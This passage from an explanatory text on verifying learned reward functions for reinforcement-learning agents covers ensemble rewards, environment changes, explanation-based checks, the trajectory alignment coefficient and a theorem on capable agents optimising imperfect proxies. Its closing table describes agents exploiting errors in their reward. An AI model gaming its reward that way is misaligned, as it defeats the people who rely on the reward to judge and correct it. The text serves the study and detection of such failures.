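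They also built a 20-by-20 grid with two halves joined by a narrow gap, in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner half. The original agents stayed there, so the data covered little of the outer half, and the reward network sometimes gave high values to cells there. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the outputs of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging helps because the networks rarely make the same mistake. If one network gives an unvisited cell 15 points and the other four give it 3, the average is 5.4, well below the 10 points available inside.

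The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. These were simple tasks with simulated judges, but Ibarz and colleagues saw similar failures in three Atari games.

Retraining can also make a good reward look bad if the learning algorithm fails. Engineers can distinguish a training failure from a bad reward by checking the new agent's score on the learned reward. If the score is low, the training failed and the test reveals little about the reward. If the score is high but the agent behaves badly, the reward is at fault.

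The main obstacle is the time and hardware needed for training. According to Ma and colleagues, training one production-level racing agent takes about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Somebody must then judge the result, because real tasks don't come with a true score.

### Changing the environment

An agent can behave perfectly in the original environment and still have the wrong reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly chooses A while it is available, but once A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the outcome the person likes least.

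The most useful changes therefore remove the option the agent would otherwise choose. For the delivery robot, an engineer could block the dirt route, move the drop-off point or add unfamiliar terrain. Adding randomness can also expose an error. Gleave and colleagues describe two grid rewards that favour the same path when every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, one of them favours a longer path further from a cliff.

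Before running the test, an engineer can use Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case calculation, described earlier, to estimate the danger of relying on one of several rewards that fit the data. The calculation assumes that the true objective is among those rewards, so the estimate can be too low if the model of the human is wrong or a feature is missing. Their efficient algorithm also handles only the simpler problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another.

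### Showing the person how the reward works

A person may be able to spot an error in the reward without waiting for an agent to act on it. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, describe a procedure for this:

1. The person picks a situation, and the agent reports the reward it expects there and how much each feature contributes.
2. The person approves or rejects this explanation.
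3. After a rejection, the agent shows explanations from two other rewards that fit the data, and the person picks the better one.
4. The agent updates its reward and tries again.

A self-driving car's training data might show drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never a dog on its own. The car may have learned to stop only for people. A person can discover this by asking about a familiar scene, if the explanation gives dogs almost no weight. For rewards that are weighted sums, each choice between a random pair of explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so about seven choices rule out 99% of them.

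In five simulated tasks, including one based on Lavaland, every method predicted preferences almost perfectly on its own demonstration data. Accuracy fell in new situations, and adding demonstrations stopped helping after 128 in the tasks with linear rewards and 1,024 in the others. Feedback on explanations improved accuracy, but the kind of explanation mattered. One kind showed only how strongly each feature affected the reward, so it identified lava as important without showing whether lava raised or lowered the reward.

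The procedure assumes that people judge explanations accurately, which is harder to do when the reward is a large network and each explanation covers one situation. The explanations also can't describe a feature the agent doesn't perceive, such as lava, although a person might notice that it is missing from the list.

The trajectory alignment coefficient, proposed by Muslimani and colleagues in 2025, asks less of the person, who only ranks some behaviours. The coefficient measures how well the reward reproduces that ranking:

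(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

The earlier car example has four options to rank: a safe trip, parking, a crash, and a gamble with a 10% chance of crashing. The reward ranks the gamble above parking, which most people would not do, but it ranks the other five pairs correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Without ties, the coefficient is prediction accuracy on a different scale. The coefficient can catch more errors than an ordinary held-out test because the engineer chooses varied behaviours and can include gambles. Both options in a pair should start from the same situation, because otherwise harmless shaping can change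 the score.

In one study, 11 practitioners chose the better of two reward functions 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The task was a small grid world, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score. Ranking 12 trajectories in that grid world gave nearly the same results as ranking 1,200. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues needed about 100 comparisons before the coefficient was clearly better than chance at predicting which reward would train the preferred agent.

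The coefficient can also be high when the reward makes a serious mistake. A reward that gets 99 of 100 pairs right scores 0.98, even if the remaining pair is the one with lava. In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues turned the coefficient into a target for training reward models, and this approach matched or beat the standard method in three simulated tasks. An engineer who uses it this way needs comparisons that weren't used in training for the final check.

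### A very capable agent with an imperfect reward

All these checks use agents of limited ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, considers what happens when the agent is good enough to find the best policy for its proxy reward in the real environment. The main theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the environment.
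- The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.
- How good an outcome is reveals nothing about whether the agent can achieve it, or about how good other outcomes are.
- A capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective does far more harm than an untrained agent acting at random.

Under these assumptions, an agent can stay above a safety threshold t only if

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(t ‖ b)

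Here b is slightly above the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary objective, and D measures how much the probabilities t and b differ. The number p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be possible and has to identify enough of them in advance.

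If t is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must then contain about 4 million bits of information about the true objective, which takes at least 4 million comparisons. With less information, the agent's expected performance falls below the threshold, which the paper calls a catastrophe. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would do better.

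The assumption that outcomes are unrelated is the hardest to accept. Somebody who dislikes one route through lava will dislike most others, and a reward model can learn that. A second theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes but still treats the groups as unrelated. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. It is unclear how far this holds for real preferences, so the theorem is better evidence of how the failure could happen than of how likely it is.

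They also prove that, even with very little information, some combination of a proxy and a limit on optimization lets an agent do better than an untrained one. The proof doesn't show how to find either. In practice, developers limit optimization by stopping training early or penalising departures from an existing policy. Updating the reward while the agent acts might also help, but the theorems don't cover it.

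For an engineer, the practical consequence is that a reward that passed with one agent needs testing again with a stronger one.

### Warning signs

The source of a reward affects which failures are most likely.

| Source of the reward | Warning sign | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Good imitation, but failure in new settings | Several rewards fit the data, or the reward works only near the demonstrated route | Train a new agent where the candidate rewards favour different behaviour |
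| Demonstrations | A high reward for something people do by mistake | The human model treats a regular mistake as a goal | Ask people to compare the habit with an alternative |
| Written reward, read as evidence | The agent avoids everything new | Worst-case planning with no information about unfamiliar features | Ask the designer about those features |
| Written reward, read as evidence | Certainty about something the designer never tested | A wrong record of the tests, or too few candidate objectives | Correct the record and widen the candidates |
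| Advice on top of a fixed reward | Faster learning towards the wrong end | The written reward is wrong, and the advice only helps the agent maximize it | Correct the reward itself |
| Advice paid as a bonus | The agent circles or repeats a step | The bonuses don't cancel over a loop | Add up the bonus around one loop |
| Preference comparisons | High accuracy on held-out data, but new agents fail | The clips show too little bad or unusual behaviour | Collect comparisons of the new agents' behaviour |
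| Preference comparisons | The learned reward keeps rising while people see no improvement | The agent is exploiting an error in the reward | Stop training and collect new judgements |
| Rubric | Answers meet more criteria but readers like them less | The rubric leaves out or underweights common faults | Have people judge answers without the rubric |
| Reward code from a language model | A high task score with strange behaviour | The score that guided the search is incomplete | Have a person watch the best agents |
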